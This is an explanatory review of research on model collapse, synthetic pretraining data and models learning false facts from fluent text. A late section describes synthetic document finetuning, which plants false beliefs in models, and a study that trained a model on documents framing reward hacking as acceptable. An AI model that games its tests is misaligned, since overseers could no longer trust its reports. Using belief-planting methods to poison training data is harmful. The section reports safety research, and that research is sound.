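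The experiment has clear limits as a forecast. Each generation started from a model that had already learned English from human text, because the team avoided training from scratch to limit carbon emissions. According to the 2023 version of the paper, further training of this kind shows only early signs of collapse. The more dramatic results came from much simpler models. A program that fits two clusters of points had shrunk them almost to a single point after 2,000 rounds, and one that draws handwritten digits was blending different digits together after 20. In the main version of the language experiment, the team also discarded all earlier data each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that collapse does not occur if developers add the new data to the old instead of replacing it.

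Image generators can get worse in a similar way. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) retrained a face generator on its own pictures. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad's team counted this as collapse, though some researchers use the word only when the error keeps growing.

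Shumailov and colleagues conclude from their results that text from before the spread of language models will become more valuable, and that companies which collected it early have an advantage. They also call for ways to trace which web pages a model wrote.

### When a small share of synthetic text is enough

Real training corpora mix human and AI-written text, so the all-synthetic experiments describe an extreme. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues study mixtures mathematically, using regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from several inputs. Some of the training examples are real, and the rest are synthetic, with answers that follow a slightly different rule. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, summarises the result as a proof that even a small synthetic fraction can trigger collapse, which here means that the model stops improving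 as developers add more data of the same mixture.

A simpler calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose that someone estimates the mean of a bell curve from n numbers, and that a share p of them come from a model whose mean is off by an amount b. Then, roughly,

expected squared error = σ²/n + p²b²

Collecting more data shrinks the first term, which comes from chance, but not the second. If 0.1% of the numbers are synthetic and b is one standard deviation, the second term is a millionth of σ², and the first term falls to that size when n reaches a million. Beyond a few million numbers, collecting more barely helps, even though 99.9% of them are real.

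The same calculation shows how mild this form of collapse can be. The estimate never becomes worse than it was with less data, and the remaining error is a thousandth of a standard deviation. A company that spends heavily on more data for small gains would care about that error, but a user would not notice it. The second term exists only because the synthetic numbers are all wrong in the same direction. If their errors were random and independent, a larger sample would average them out. Text from one popular model is likely to repeat the same mistakes, so the assumption is reasonable in many cases, but it does not hold for every error.

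The danger is greater for narrow topics, because a model's error on a topic depends on how much of the text about that topic is AI-written. Suppose AI-written text makes up 0.1% of a corpus but half of the pages on some new technique. For questions about that technique, the lasting error in the example is half a standard deviation instead of a thousandth. A flood of generated surveys on a new topic, like the one Lin and colleagues describe, could produce such a high share. Larger models may not help, since Xie and Hu report that larger models tend to amplify collapse.

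### How the damage grows with the share

In June 2026, Wang published an experiment that varied the share of synthetic text in the training data. Wang used the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, which has 124 million parameters. The first generation was trained further on 2,000 short samples of real Wikipedia text. For each of the next seven generations, Wang mixed text from the previous model with new real samples, 2,000 in total, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on the mixture. A control series followed the same steps with only real text. Wang ran every series three times and measured perplexity on 500 real samples that the models had not seen.

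| Synthetic share | Perplexity at the start | Perplexity in the eighth generation | Excess over control after one round | Excess over control after seven rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.52 | 33.47 | – | – |
| 25% | 33.52 | 34.40 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 33.52 | 35.91 | 1.87 | 2.44 |
| 75% | 33.52 | 38.55 | 3.68 | 5.08 |
| 100% | 33.52 | 126.92 | 15.49 | 93.45 |

Damage rose with the share of synthetic text at every step, but going from 75% to 100% added far more than going from 0% to 75%. In the mixed series, over 70% of the damage came in the first round, and perplexity then rose by 0.3% to 1.4% per generation relative to the control. In the all-synthetic series, it rose by about 20% per generation. Real text seems to keep each new model close to the original even when it makes up only a quarter of the data. A slow rise in perplexity fitted the mixed results better than a plateau,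 so real text did not stop the decline completely.

The all-synthetic models also wrote less varied text, and the share of two-word sequences that were distinct fell from 68% to 38%. On a collection of Shakespeare's writing, the pattern was the same but the damage was larger. Perplexity rose from 33.66 to 37.60 when half the text was synthetic and to 220.77 when all of it was. Wang suspects that Shakespeare's language is less repetitive and so loses more in each sample.

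A new model trained on web text learns from the output of many other models, not just its own predecessor. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) found little earlier research on the effects of this over time. Wang tested it by drawing the synthetic text from one, three or five models while keeping the total amount fixed. With no real text, using five sources reduced the final excess from 87.6 points to 85.6, a difference that may be due to chance. When half the text was real, the number of sources had no detectable effect. But all the sources were versions of GPT-2, so they probably shared most of their gaps. The test does not show what would happen with models from several companies.

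Wang also builds a model of the whole cycle from the mathematics of epidemics, in which contaminated text "infects" models and contaminated models infect text. Contamination persists if a quantity called R₀ is above 1:

R₀ = √(β_D β_M / [(γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)])

D and M stand for data and models. The β terms are the rates at which each becomes contaminated, the γ terms are the rates at which people clean or retrain them, and the μ terms are the rates at which they go out of use. Wang's three scenarios give values of 1.10, 2.62 and 6.63, which Wang describes as illustrations, not measurements. One input is especially doubtful because it uses figures for the spread of AI text from 2023 to 2025, which the paper credits to two works from 2024.

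The GPT-2 results are more solid, but their scale limits what they can show. Each round used at most 256,000 tokens, about a billionth of the raw text behind the public corpus DCLM-Baseline. A sample this small loses rare cases quickly, which probably exaggerates the damage compared with full-scale training. Starting every round from a fresh copy of GPT-2 has the opposite effect, because it restores what the model originally learned from human text. The experiment is good evidence that the synthetic share matters and that some real text greatly slows the decline in this setting. It does not show how much a current model's perplexity would rise. It also included no synthetic share between zero and 25%, so it does not test the claim about tiny fractions. And because perplexity is an average over all the text, a model could lose many rare facts with little change in its score and still write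 fluently about the subjects involved.

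## The case that collapse is avoidable

The most severe results on model collapse assume that developers throw away all earlier data before each round of training. Shumailov's team made this assumption for the bell curve and for the main version of their language experiment. Critics answer that real developers don't work this way. The pages used to train one model are still on the web when developers train the next, which can learn from both those pages and any text the first model has added. For several kinds of simple model, researchers have proved that keeping the old data limits the damage.

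### Replacing old data or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared two assumptions, which they call "replace" and "accumulate". Under replace, every model after the first learns only from its predecessor's output. Under accumulate, each model learns from the original real data and the output of all earlier models. Neither adds new real data, so the real share of an accumulating dataset falls from a half for the second model to a third for the third and 5% for the twentieth.

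Their proof concerns linear regression, in which a model multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight and adds up the results to predict a number. The first model learns its weights from T real examples, whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². It then produces new answers for the same inputs, again with noise, and the next model learns from these. The test error is the expected squared gap between a model's prediction and the true value without the noise. For the nth model,

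test error under replace = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

test error under accumulate = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Dohmatob and colleagues derived the replace formula in earlier work. The sum in the accumulate formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the error stays less than 65% above the first model's, no matter how many rounds follow.

The table works this out for noise of 1, ten inputs and 111 examples per round, which make the first factor 10/100.

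| What each new model learns from | 1st model | 20th model | 1,000th model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous model's output (replace) | 0.100 | 2.000 | 100.000 |
| The previous model's output, in ever larger amounts | 0.100 | 0.360 | 0.749 |
| All data so far (accumulate) | 0.100 | 0.160 | 0.164 |

The difference comes from how much each new error counts. Under replace, each model's weights equal the previous model's weights plus a new random error. Under accumulate, the nth model's weights are the average of the weights that each of the n batches would give separately. The older batches average to the previous model's weights, and the new batch gives those same weights plus a new error. Averaging therefore divides that error by n and its expected square by n².

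An accumulating dataset is also a larger one, so the middle row of the table shows the effect of size alone. In this variant, each model learns only from its predecessor's output, but the amount of output grows to match the accumulated data. The error rises much more slowly than under plain replacement, roughly as the logarithm of n, but it has no upper limit unless the old data are kept.

### Tests on small language models

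Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. In each round they trained a new model from scratch and had it write a dataset as large as the original. They measured test loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

For the smallest model size, loss started at 1.82. By the fourth model in the sequence, it had risen to 2.39 under replace and fallen to 1.74 under accumulate. By the tenth model under replace, it was 2.91, which means that perplexity had risen from about 6 to about 18. Three larger model sizes showed the same pattern. When the team lowered the temperature so that the models wrote less varied stories, the fourth model's loss was 5.82 under replace and 1.75 under accumulate.

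A larger dataset means more training steps, which could lower the loss by themselves, so the improvement under accumulate does not show that the models learned anything from the synthetic stories. But dataset size does not explain the gap between accumulate and replace, because the loss under replace still rose to 2.18 when the team gave that series equally large datasets.

The experiment accumulated data for only a few rounds, and the stories it treated as real data were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The stories were also meant for kindergarten children, so they contained few rare words or specialist facts for a model to lose. The experiment is good evidence that keeping old data protects a model's average performance, but a poor test of whether doing so protects rare knowledge.

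The team also retrained an image generator on celebrity faces, and its error kept rising slowly even when the data accumulated. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. By contrast, a model that generates molecules showed almost no change when its data accumulated.

### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Part of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. In March 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues reported finding eight definitions in 28 papers on the subject, which they sorted into three families. Two of the four authors had worked on the study of accumulating data, so the paper is partly a defence of their own approach.

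| What changes | A model has collapsed if... |
|---|---|
| Its average error on real data | the error rises at all; it rises catastrophically; or it keeps rising without limit |
| The range of things it produces | the output loses nearly all its variety; major types of data vanish or blend together; rare cases vanish; or things appear that real data would never contain |
| The value of more data | extra data stop improving the model at the usual rate |

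The regression model that accumulates data has collapsed under the first definition in the table, because its error rises, but not under the third, because the rise has a limit. The two camps have disagreed in the same way about Alemohammad's face generator, whose error levelled off when training kept a fixed set of real faces. Alemohammad's team concluded that the real faces only delay an inevitable decline, while Gerstgrasser's team concluded that accumulating data prevents collapse.

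Schaeffer and colleagues then asked which definitions describe a likely future. They assume that developers will keep using more computing power and more and better data, as Meta did when it went from 1.4 trillion training tokens to 15 trillion in three generations of Llama models. They also assume that synthetic text will add to real text instead of replacing it. Under these conditions, they expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error.

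They also estimated how long total collapse would take in a process like the repeated die rolls, where eventually only one number is left. The expected number of rounds is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy, a measure of how varied the original data are. They say that with a quadrillion tokens of public text, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing any effect.

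But that estimate is for the last item to survive, and rare facts disappear much sooner. The formula from Suresh's team guarantees only a 63% chance that something occurring three times in the original text will last three rounds. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that rare cases will be lost and say that nobody knows how many or how quickly. They also know of no research that connects the definitions outside the first family to whether data accumulate. The main argument for optimism therefore rests on average error, which can hide the loss of rare facts.

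Developers may also train on a sample of the accumulated data because using all of it costs too much. In experiments, the test loss seems to level off in this case too, but as of early 2025 nobody had proved that it must.

### What the newer proofs require

In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) extended the result on accumulating data beyond linear regression to maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable and is roughly how developers train language models. Their process starts with n real examples and adds n synthetic ones each round. They proved that, with high probability, the distance between the model's parameters and the true ones stays below a bound that shrinks as 1/√n and does not depend on the number of rounds. The n required for this guarantee grows very slowly with the number of rounds.

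The proof assumes that the model's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters, that anything possible under one choice of parameters is also possible under the others, and that the data contain enough information to determine every parameter. Barzilai and Shamir think that neural networks mostly meet these conditions, at least approximately. They do not give values for the constants in the bound, so the bound cannot be used to calculate how much data a particular language model would need.

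They also constructed cases in which accumulating data does not help. In one, the real numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model fits them almost perfectly but gives a tiny probability to numbers between 2 and 3. However large n is, there is some fixed chance that one of the n synthetic numbers lands there. Some of the available models have an extremely tall, narrow spike, and putting the spike on the stray number makes the data as a whole most probable. But any model with such a spike also moves much of its probability away from the true range. The second model can therefore be far off even though half of its data are real.

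Another construction works for every sample size n. The number of rounds before collapse can grow as slowly as log log n, which is only about 3 when n is a trillion. Barzilai and Shamir call both examples artificial and doubt that anything similar could happen without such abrupt jumps. The examples still disprove the claim that keeping the old data always prevents collapse. Preventing it also requires that a model not overreact to a single odd example.

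Keeping old data limits the damage but does not make models better. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, asked when models can improve even though developers cannot tell which of their data are synthetic. In their simplified language model, each round's data are a mixture. A share α is new human text and the rest comes from the latest model, while earlier data are gone. If every round uses the same large number of examples, the expected squared error settles at about

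first model's error ÷ (1 − (1 − α)²)

If the amount of training data stays the same from round to round, the error is 1.3 times the first model's when half the text is new human text, and 5.3 times when a tenth is. If the amount of data grows without limit, the error falls to zero for any fixed share of human text, however small.

This result depends on new human text. Bakshi and Chakraborty proved that without it, no later round can beat the best possible use of the original data, even if all the data accumulate, because generated text contains no information about the world that wasn't in the original data. They also trained a small GPT-2-style model on film plots from Wikipedia. The model got much worse when trained only on synthetic plots and stayed about the same when synthetic plots accumulated. It improved in one of the two series that added unused real plots, though the paper is inconsistent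 about which one.

This is compatible with the proof by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues that even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving, because the two results assume different sources of synthetic data. In the proof, the data come from a fixed source that is always wrong by the same amount. In Bakshi and Chakraborty's process, the latest model writes the synthetic data, so the data become more accurate as the models improve. The web contains both kinds of text, because pages from old and weak models stay online after better ones arrive.

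Web text also comes from many models that learn from each other. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, draw this as a network with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. They count a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be if the model had trained on the same amount of natural data. In their analysis, a model avoids collapse if everything it learns from can be traced to a stable source, such as human text or a model that no longer changes. If one of its sources trains only on its own output, that source's errors spread to the model even if the model also has a stable source. Outsiders know too little about companies' training data to draw this network for the models now in use.

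### Rewriting real pages on purpose

Developers also train on synthetic text deliberately, which would make little sense if it always did harm. One common method is to have a model rewrite real web pages. For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens this way to find out which design choices matter.

1. They took pages that a classifier had rated as highly educational from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text.
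2. A model with about a billion parameters rewrote each page as a tutorial, a list of questions and answers, a table or a maths problem.
3. They mixed the rewritten text with an equal amount of original FineWeb text.
4. They trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 21 billion tokens of the mixture and averaged its scores on 12 tests.

Training on the original pages alone gave a score of 11.82. The best collection of unrewritten web text that they tried, DCLM, scored 13.77.

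| Format | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Table | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Maths problem | 15.20 | 15.31 |

All four mixtures beat both baselines. When the team varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, the trained model beat DCLM at every share and did best at 60% to 80%, with a score of 16.8. The prompt mattered more than the size of the model that did the rewriting. With the maths prompt, the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 produced slightly better training text than the 27-billion version (15.31 against 14.76). An older prompt that asked for knowledge in a textbook style scored only 11.81. The team used its findings to build FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens, whose best part scored 17.18.

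These results look very different from Wang's GPT-2 experiment, in which every share of synthetic data did harm. One reason is that Wang measured perplexity, while Niklaus and colleagues used test questions. They warn that some of the gain may come from the rewritten text resembling the tests, and their models did worse than the DCLM baseline on two tests of everyday reasoning. Another reason for the difference is that each rewritten piece takes its content from a different real page, which leaves the model less room to fall back on its most likely outputs.

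Variety in the rewritten text still mattered. Two of the models that did the rewriting, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, had the same number of parameters. All of the 1,000 maths outputs examined from Qwen 3 had a clear problem and solution, but 115 opened with identical text. Only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had a complete solution, but no opening appeared more than three times. The model trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. Test scores therefore depend on something other than whether the training text is correct and complete, and a high score is not evidence that the rewritten pages are true.

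Developers who use AI to rewrite web pages for training have several advantages over those who find AI-written surveys in a crawl. They know which text is synthetic, decide how much of it to use and keep the original pages. They can also test a rewriting prompt by training a small model on its output, and drop the prompt if it works badly. An AI-written survey on the web may have no source page, and developers who cannot recognise such surveys as synthetic cannot control how much of their training data they make up.

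Even so, the procedure tests the finished model and never checks the facts in a rewritten page against its source. If a rewriting model turned an 18% saving into 81%, none of the four steps would catch it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book that covers synthetic training data, describes mixing in human text as the standard protection against collapse. It also cites research in which small models trained on a larger model's output often failed on rare knowledge.

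### The errors that remain

The error can be bounded and still be large. In the regression example, the twentieth model's error is 0.160 if 19 of its 20 batches are synthetic. If all 20 were real, it would be about 0.0045, or 35 times smaller. The accumulating model never collapses, but it also gains nothing from the 19 additional batches, which would matter to a company that expects each new model to benefit from a larger corpus.

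New human text would help, but its share may shrink as AI-written text becomes cheaper. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied this case with bell curves. In their model, old data stay in the pool, and each round adds a mixture of real and synthetic numbers that aren't labelled as such. They proved that the estimate approaches the truth for any fixed share of real data above zero. The share can also shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. A decline as 1/ln t, where t is the number of rounds, is slow enough and leaves about 7% after a million rounds, but a decline as 1/√t, which leaves 0.1%, is too fast.

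But approaching the truth can take an impractical amount of data. If less than half of each new batch is synthetic, halving the expected squared error of the mean takes about twice as much data, the same as with purely real data. It takes four times as much when 75% of each batch is synthetic, 32 times as much at 90%, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99%. In the team's simulation with 90% synthetic data, the error rose by 25% before it began to fall. When they retrained an image generator with a large share of synthetic data, its quality stopped improving after some rounds, which their theory does not predict.

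Removing synthetic data would help most where there is a lot of it. When 90% to 95% of each batch was synthetic, a pool of a million numbers was only as informative as about a thousandth of the real numbers in it. But the output of better models is harder to detect. Bakshi and Chakraborty point out that when a model's output differs little from real data, even an ideal detector does little better than guessing.

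The averages in these proofs can also hide large differences between subjects. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* that collapse will first reach low-resource languages, which have little text online and little money to collect more. These languages are already in the tail of a multilingual corpus. Their synthetic share may also rise faster, because almost anyone can generate text cheaply, while the amount of human text online depends more on a community's resources. The estimate that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing collapse assumes far more data than these languages have. Their speakers also face a difficult choice, because adding AI-written text keeps the language visible in large corpora but contaminates what little text it has.

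The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it, mainly a preliminary test with GPT-2 for which the paper gives two different sample sizes. Jarvis and colleagues also consider that synthetic text may make up the same share in every language, in which case widely used languages might suffer first. The rewriting experiments cannot settle the question, because Niklaus and colleagues tested their models only in English.

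A specialist technical topic can be in the same position as a small language. Suppose AI writes a quarter of all new text but nine tenths of the new text about one recent technique. If Turgeman and Tirer's rates applied, halving the error would take twice as much data for the whole corpus and 32 times as much for the technique. Only a few groups may be working on the technique, and they are unlikely to write 32 times as many papers.

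## The case that false but fluent text is the real danger

The arguments about collapse mostly concern how well a model predicts ordinary text. Some researchers think this overlooks a more serious risk, that a model will learn wrong dates, figures and findings from pages that look sound while still writing well and doing well on general tests. An upper limit on the average error would then matter little, because the errors that mislead readers hardly affect the average.

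Test loss can barely change when a model learns false figures from fluent text. It is the average of −ln p over all tokens of a real text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. If training on faulty pages lowers the probability of a correct figure from 0.9 to 0.01, the loss on that token rises from 0.11 to 4.61. If one token in 10,000 is such a figure and nothing else changes, the average loss rises by 0.00045 and perplexity goes from 12 to 12.005, even though the model now gets nearly all of these figures wrong. The loss may even fall if the test text comes from a crawl that contains the same wrong figures. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, therefore argues for measures that respond to rare cases instead of averages.

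### Confident wrong answers

In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion parameters. In each round, they took 8,000 short passages from Wikipedia, had the latest model write continuations for some or all of them, and trained the model briefly on the resulting text. The synthetic share of that text was 25%, 50% or 100%, and they ran about 15 rounds. After each round, they tested the model on 100 questions in each of five subjects, such as world religions and US history.

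The team describes three stages. In the first, the model answers as reliably as before. In the second, which they call knowledge collapse, it still answers in the right format and with high confidence but gets more answers wrong. In the third, it stops following the question and produces repetitive or meaningless text, and its accuracy drops to 28% or less, compared with 25% for guessing. The all-synthetic series went through all three stages. The half-synthetic series began giving confident wrong answers about midway, and the 25% series did so only in later rounds.

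One question was about Spanish motives in the Americas. The original model chose the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. By the sixth round of the 25% series, the model chose "escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 0.936, and its output included the claim that this was explicit in the text.

The results are good evidence that the model makes confident errors, but weaker evidence that standard measures miss them. Perplexity on real Wikipedia text also rose, in one series to about 170. The perplexity of the model's own output stayed flat for several rounds, but few developers would rely on that measure alone. All three series also contained synthetic text, so the study does not establish how much the model would have forgotten after 15 rounds on real passages. When the team trained on passages about religion, accuracy on the religion questions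 fell about 15 times more slowly at the same synthetic share, so some of the loss may have come from training on unrelated text. The model's wrong answers also did not come from false statements in the training data, as they might in a model trained on faulty surveys.

### Reports that leave out the illness

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) examines medical text, where rare cases matter most. The researchers trained GPT-2 on 216,307 chest X-ray reports and had it generate the same number. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on the generated reports alone, and repeated this for four rounds. The vocabulary of the reports fell from 12,078 words to about 200. In the sample they examined, no report from the last generation mentioned a mass, a nodule or a fracture.

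Another experiment trained successive models to write reports from X-ray images. All 9,781 images were real, but each model after the first learned from its predecessor's reports. Over four rounds, the rate of reports that listed nothing acute despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The models' detection rate for five serious conditions fell from 80% to 8%, while the share of reports with invented content stayed at about 20%. So the reports got worse mainly by leaving things out. A series of surveys could go wrong in the same way if each one repeated a method's successes and dropped the conditions under which it fails.

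Some of the paper's numbers conflict. According to the paper, the last model reported a collapsed lung in 95% of images but also classed 95% as normal. The physicians' assessment does not depend on these counts. Two of them edited 100 AI-written discharge summaries to make them fit for use, without knowing which generation had produced each one. They changed 57% of the text in the first generation and 88% in the third and fourth.

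The team also tried mixing in real reports. They again used GPT-2, with 5,000 reports per round and a new sample of real ones each time.

| Real share of each round's reports | Perplexity on real reports after four rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 211.5 |
| 25% | 8.19 |
| 50% | 6.81 |
| 75% | 6.21 |

The model that started every series had a perplexity of about 5.4. By this measure, 25% real text prevented nearly all the damage, much as it did in Wang's experiment with Wikipedia. But perplexity is an average, and it did not reflect an extreme loss of variety. The reports from the 25% series contained only 43 different words, fewer than the 62 in the series without real text. The team generated the reports at a low temperature, which probably worsened the loss. He and colleagues suggest that real data may need to make up at least 50% to 75% of the total, though they expect the threshold to vary between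 medical fields.

### Text that was true when someone wrote it

A page can also be accurate when it appears and wrong by the time a model learns from it. Le (2026) tested this in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* with 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities. Le repeatedly trained OPT-125M, the model from the *Nature* study, on a mixture of text from the previous model and sentences that gave people's current cities. Between rounds, each person moved to another city with a fixed probability.

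In one version, each model started from its predecessor's parameters and 30% of its training text was current. When nobody moved, the models named the right city for 65% of the people on average. When each person had a 40% chance of moving between rounds, the models named the right city for 28% and an outdated one for 21%. Models trained only on current text got about 53% right however often people moved, and at most 3% of their answers were outdated.

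Technical surveys contain many claims that expire like this, such as which method holds the record on a benchmark. A model that has learned an old record will output it as fluently as a current one. The experiment used one simple kind of fact and a small model, so its percentages don't indicate how many of a current model's answers are out of date.

### What models learn from false documents

In the experiments discussed so far, researchers trained models on generated text and waited for errors to appear. Others have planted a specific falsehood in the training documents to see whether the model adopts it. They developed this method, called synthetic document finetuning, for safety research, where a model that accepts a false claim about its situation can be useful. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models adopt such falsehoods.

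1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim is true.
2. A language model used the description to write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers.
3. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B further on the mixture.
4. They tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, stuck to it when challenged, and represented it internally in the same way as true statements.

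One of the 24 false claims was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests for it included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained models usually reasoned from the false claims, except in some tests of the most absurd ones. Telling a model that its recent training included something false and that it should answer from common sense made only a slight difference. In a reasoning model, up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking before the answer had almost no effect.

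The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Training worked better for false claims to which the original model assigned a higher probability, and that probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation on most of the tests. Invented technical figures are therefore probably among the easier falsehoods to teach, because a wrong benchmark score is often as plausible as the right one.

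Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents:

- **Number.** The models typically began to adopt a false claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. The least plausible claims needed more.
- **Repetition.** For plausible claims, training many times on a smaller set of documents worked about as well as training once on a large set.
- **Variety.** More varied documents made little difference to direct questions but made the models much more likely to apply the claim in other contexts.
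- **Consistency.** Documents worked better when they agreed with each other and stated the claim clearly. This mattered much more than whether they looked realistic.
- **Named sources.** It made no difference whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, fictional ones or none at all.

The last result suggests that attaching a nonexistent reference to a claim would not make a model less likely to learn it. The result conflicts with earlier work, cited in the paper, where models learned more from sources that looked reliable.

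Training on false documents can also affect a model's judgement on other subjects. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained 25 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim. They then asked each model whether unrelated things were real. For made-up things that the models had never seen, such as a mineral called orrenite, the average probability of the answer "real" rose from 0.008 to 0.343. The models still recognised real things, and their scores on three general benchmarks did not change measurably, so those benchmarks alone would not have revealed the problem.

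The same paper gives an example of a false claim gaining support as a model passes it on. Sutradhar and Roger trained another model to treat any claim in its prompt as true. They gave it a false claim about a "Steinmann thermal compression effect" in the Earth's crust and asked for a technical report. The report named a Hermann Steinmann as the discoverer and cited a ten-year experiment and a research consortium, all apparently made up by the model.

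These tests measure behaviour, so it is hard to tell whether a model has accepted a claim or is only repeating what it was trained to say. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model's apparent beliefs may be role-play or hold only in some contexts. Someone who reads the model's survey sees the same claim either way.

Researchers have also used the method to change what a model reads about AI systems. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its tests to get a high score without doing the task properly. The documents presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct because it helps developers find and fix the flaws. The researchers tested whether a model trained on these documents could learn reward hacking without also starting to misbehave in other ways.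 The documents did not have this protective effect. But the researchers added them to a finished model, so the experiment does not show what the same text would do in a pretraining corpus.

### The faster route through search

A model with a search tool can repeat false text without any training. Druck and Smith simulated what happens when some of the pages it retrieves are articles based on its own earlier answers. They used 1,019 questions that have no single right answer, such as which video games are the best of all time, and started with real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for each question. In each round:

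1. The model answered the question ten times, using the pages it had.
2. A model expanded one or more of the answers into online articles, with instructions not to change their content.
3. The articles replaced all the pages, replaced one of them, or joined a growing pool from which a search tool picked the most relevant passages.

A question counted as collapsed when all ten answers named the same things or, for questions about general advice, said essentially the same thing. This happened in 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%). The version with a search tool is the most realistic. In its largest run, with 742 questions, the share of collapsed questions rose from 7% to 74% over at most 30 rounds. Chance partly determined which answers survived. All ten of the first answers about video games included *Half-Life*, but by the tenth round it had disappeared.

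In a set of 101 questions, the answers to about 3% had collapsed before the model saw any of its own articles. That share rose to 22.8% when the researchers replaced just one of the original pages with one of those articles, and to 28.7% when they replaced every page. The model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, other AI-written pages 9.4% and human-written pages 7.4%. Even among pages that a model had given top marks for relevance, organisation and directness, the answering model cited its own articles at almost three times the rate of the others. Without such articles, the answers did not collapse.

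The study measured how similar answers were, not whether they were true, so it bears only indirectly on false text. It left out factual questions because their answers should agree anyway. When models without search invented three different titles for Kalai's dissertation, the disagreement gave readers a reason to doubt them. But if a search tool keeps returning pages based on the same mistaken answer, asking again will produce the same mistake. The simulations also made such repetition more likely than it is on the web, because they added no new human-written pages and the articles stayed very close to the model's answers. Druck and Smith do not claim to have shown that collapse is already happening in commercial systems.

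### How far the laboratory results carry over

The main objection to the document experiments is that they used an unrealistic amount of false text. False documents made up half of the training text in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues. Even 10,000 such documents contain only about five million tokens, or one three-millionth of the 15 trillion that Meta used for a recent Llama model. The models also trained on the false documents last, which probably gave those documents extra weight. And many specialist techniques do not have 2,000 pages written about them, let alone 2,000 that repeat the same mistake.

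In another respect, instilling a false belief was harder in the experiments than it would be in real conditions. The original Llama model had presumably seen the correct baking temperature on many pages, which the false documents had to outweigh. A wrong figure about a technique from last month would compete with almost no correct text. Nobody has shown whether the number of false documents or their share of the corpus matters more, so we can't tell from either argument how much false text a model would have to read.

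A true claim may also prevail if it appears more often than any single false one. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work in which models given conflicting claims tended to repeat the most frequent one. Suppose ten pages correctly give a technique's saving as 18%, and 30 AI-written pages give wrong figures. If the wrong figures are all different, 18% is still the most common. If all 30 pages give 81%, because they were copied from each other or came from the same model, the wrong figure is three times as common as the right one. The effect of the errors therefore depends on how often they agree as well as how many there are.

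Outvoting also works against new facts, because old pages outnumber new ones at first. Le simulated a population that learns from a model and writes the text for the next one, with 5% of facts changing each round. To keep the model 70% accurate, 12% of the text has to come from people who checked the facts themselves if the model repeats each claim as often as it occurs in the text, and 32% if the model always gives the majority's answer. Making a model ignore uncommon claims thus protects it from isolated errors but also makes it slower to adopt corrections.

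### What would decide between the three views

The existing studies are hard to compare. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues complain in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* that researchers use different tools, scopes and measures of collapse, and they are building a common framework for such tests. A more decisive experiment would train three models from scratch on the same large body of real text. One would get nothing else, another would also get accurate AI-written surveys, and the third would get the same surveys with a known set of wrong figures planted in them. The researchers would then measure test loss, accuracy on rare facts and how often each model repeats the planted figures. They would also have to repeat the cycle, with each generation of models writing surveys to train the next.

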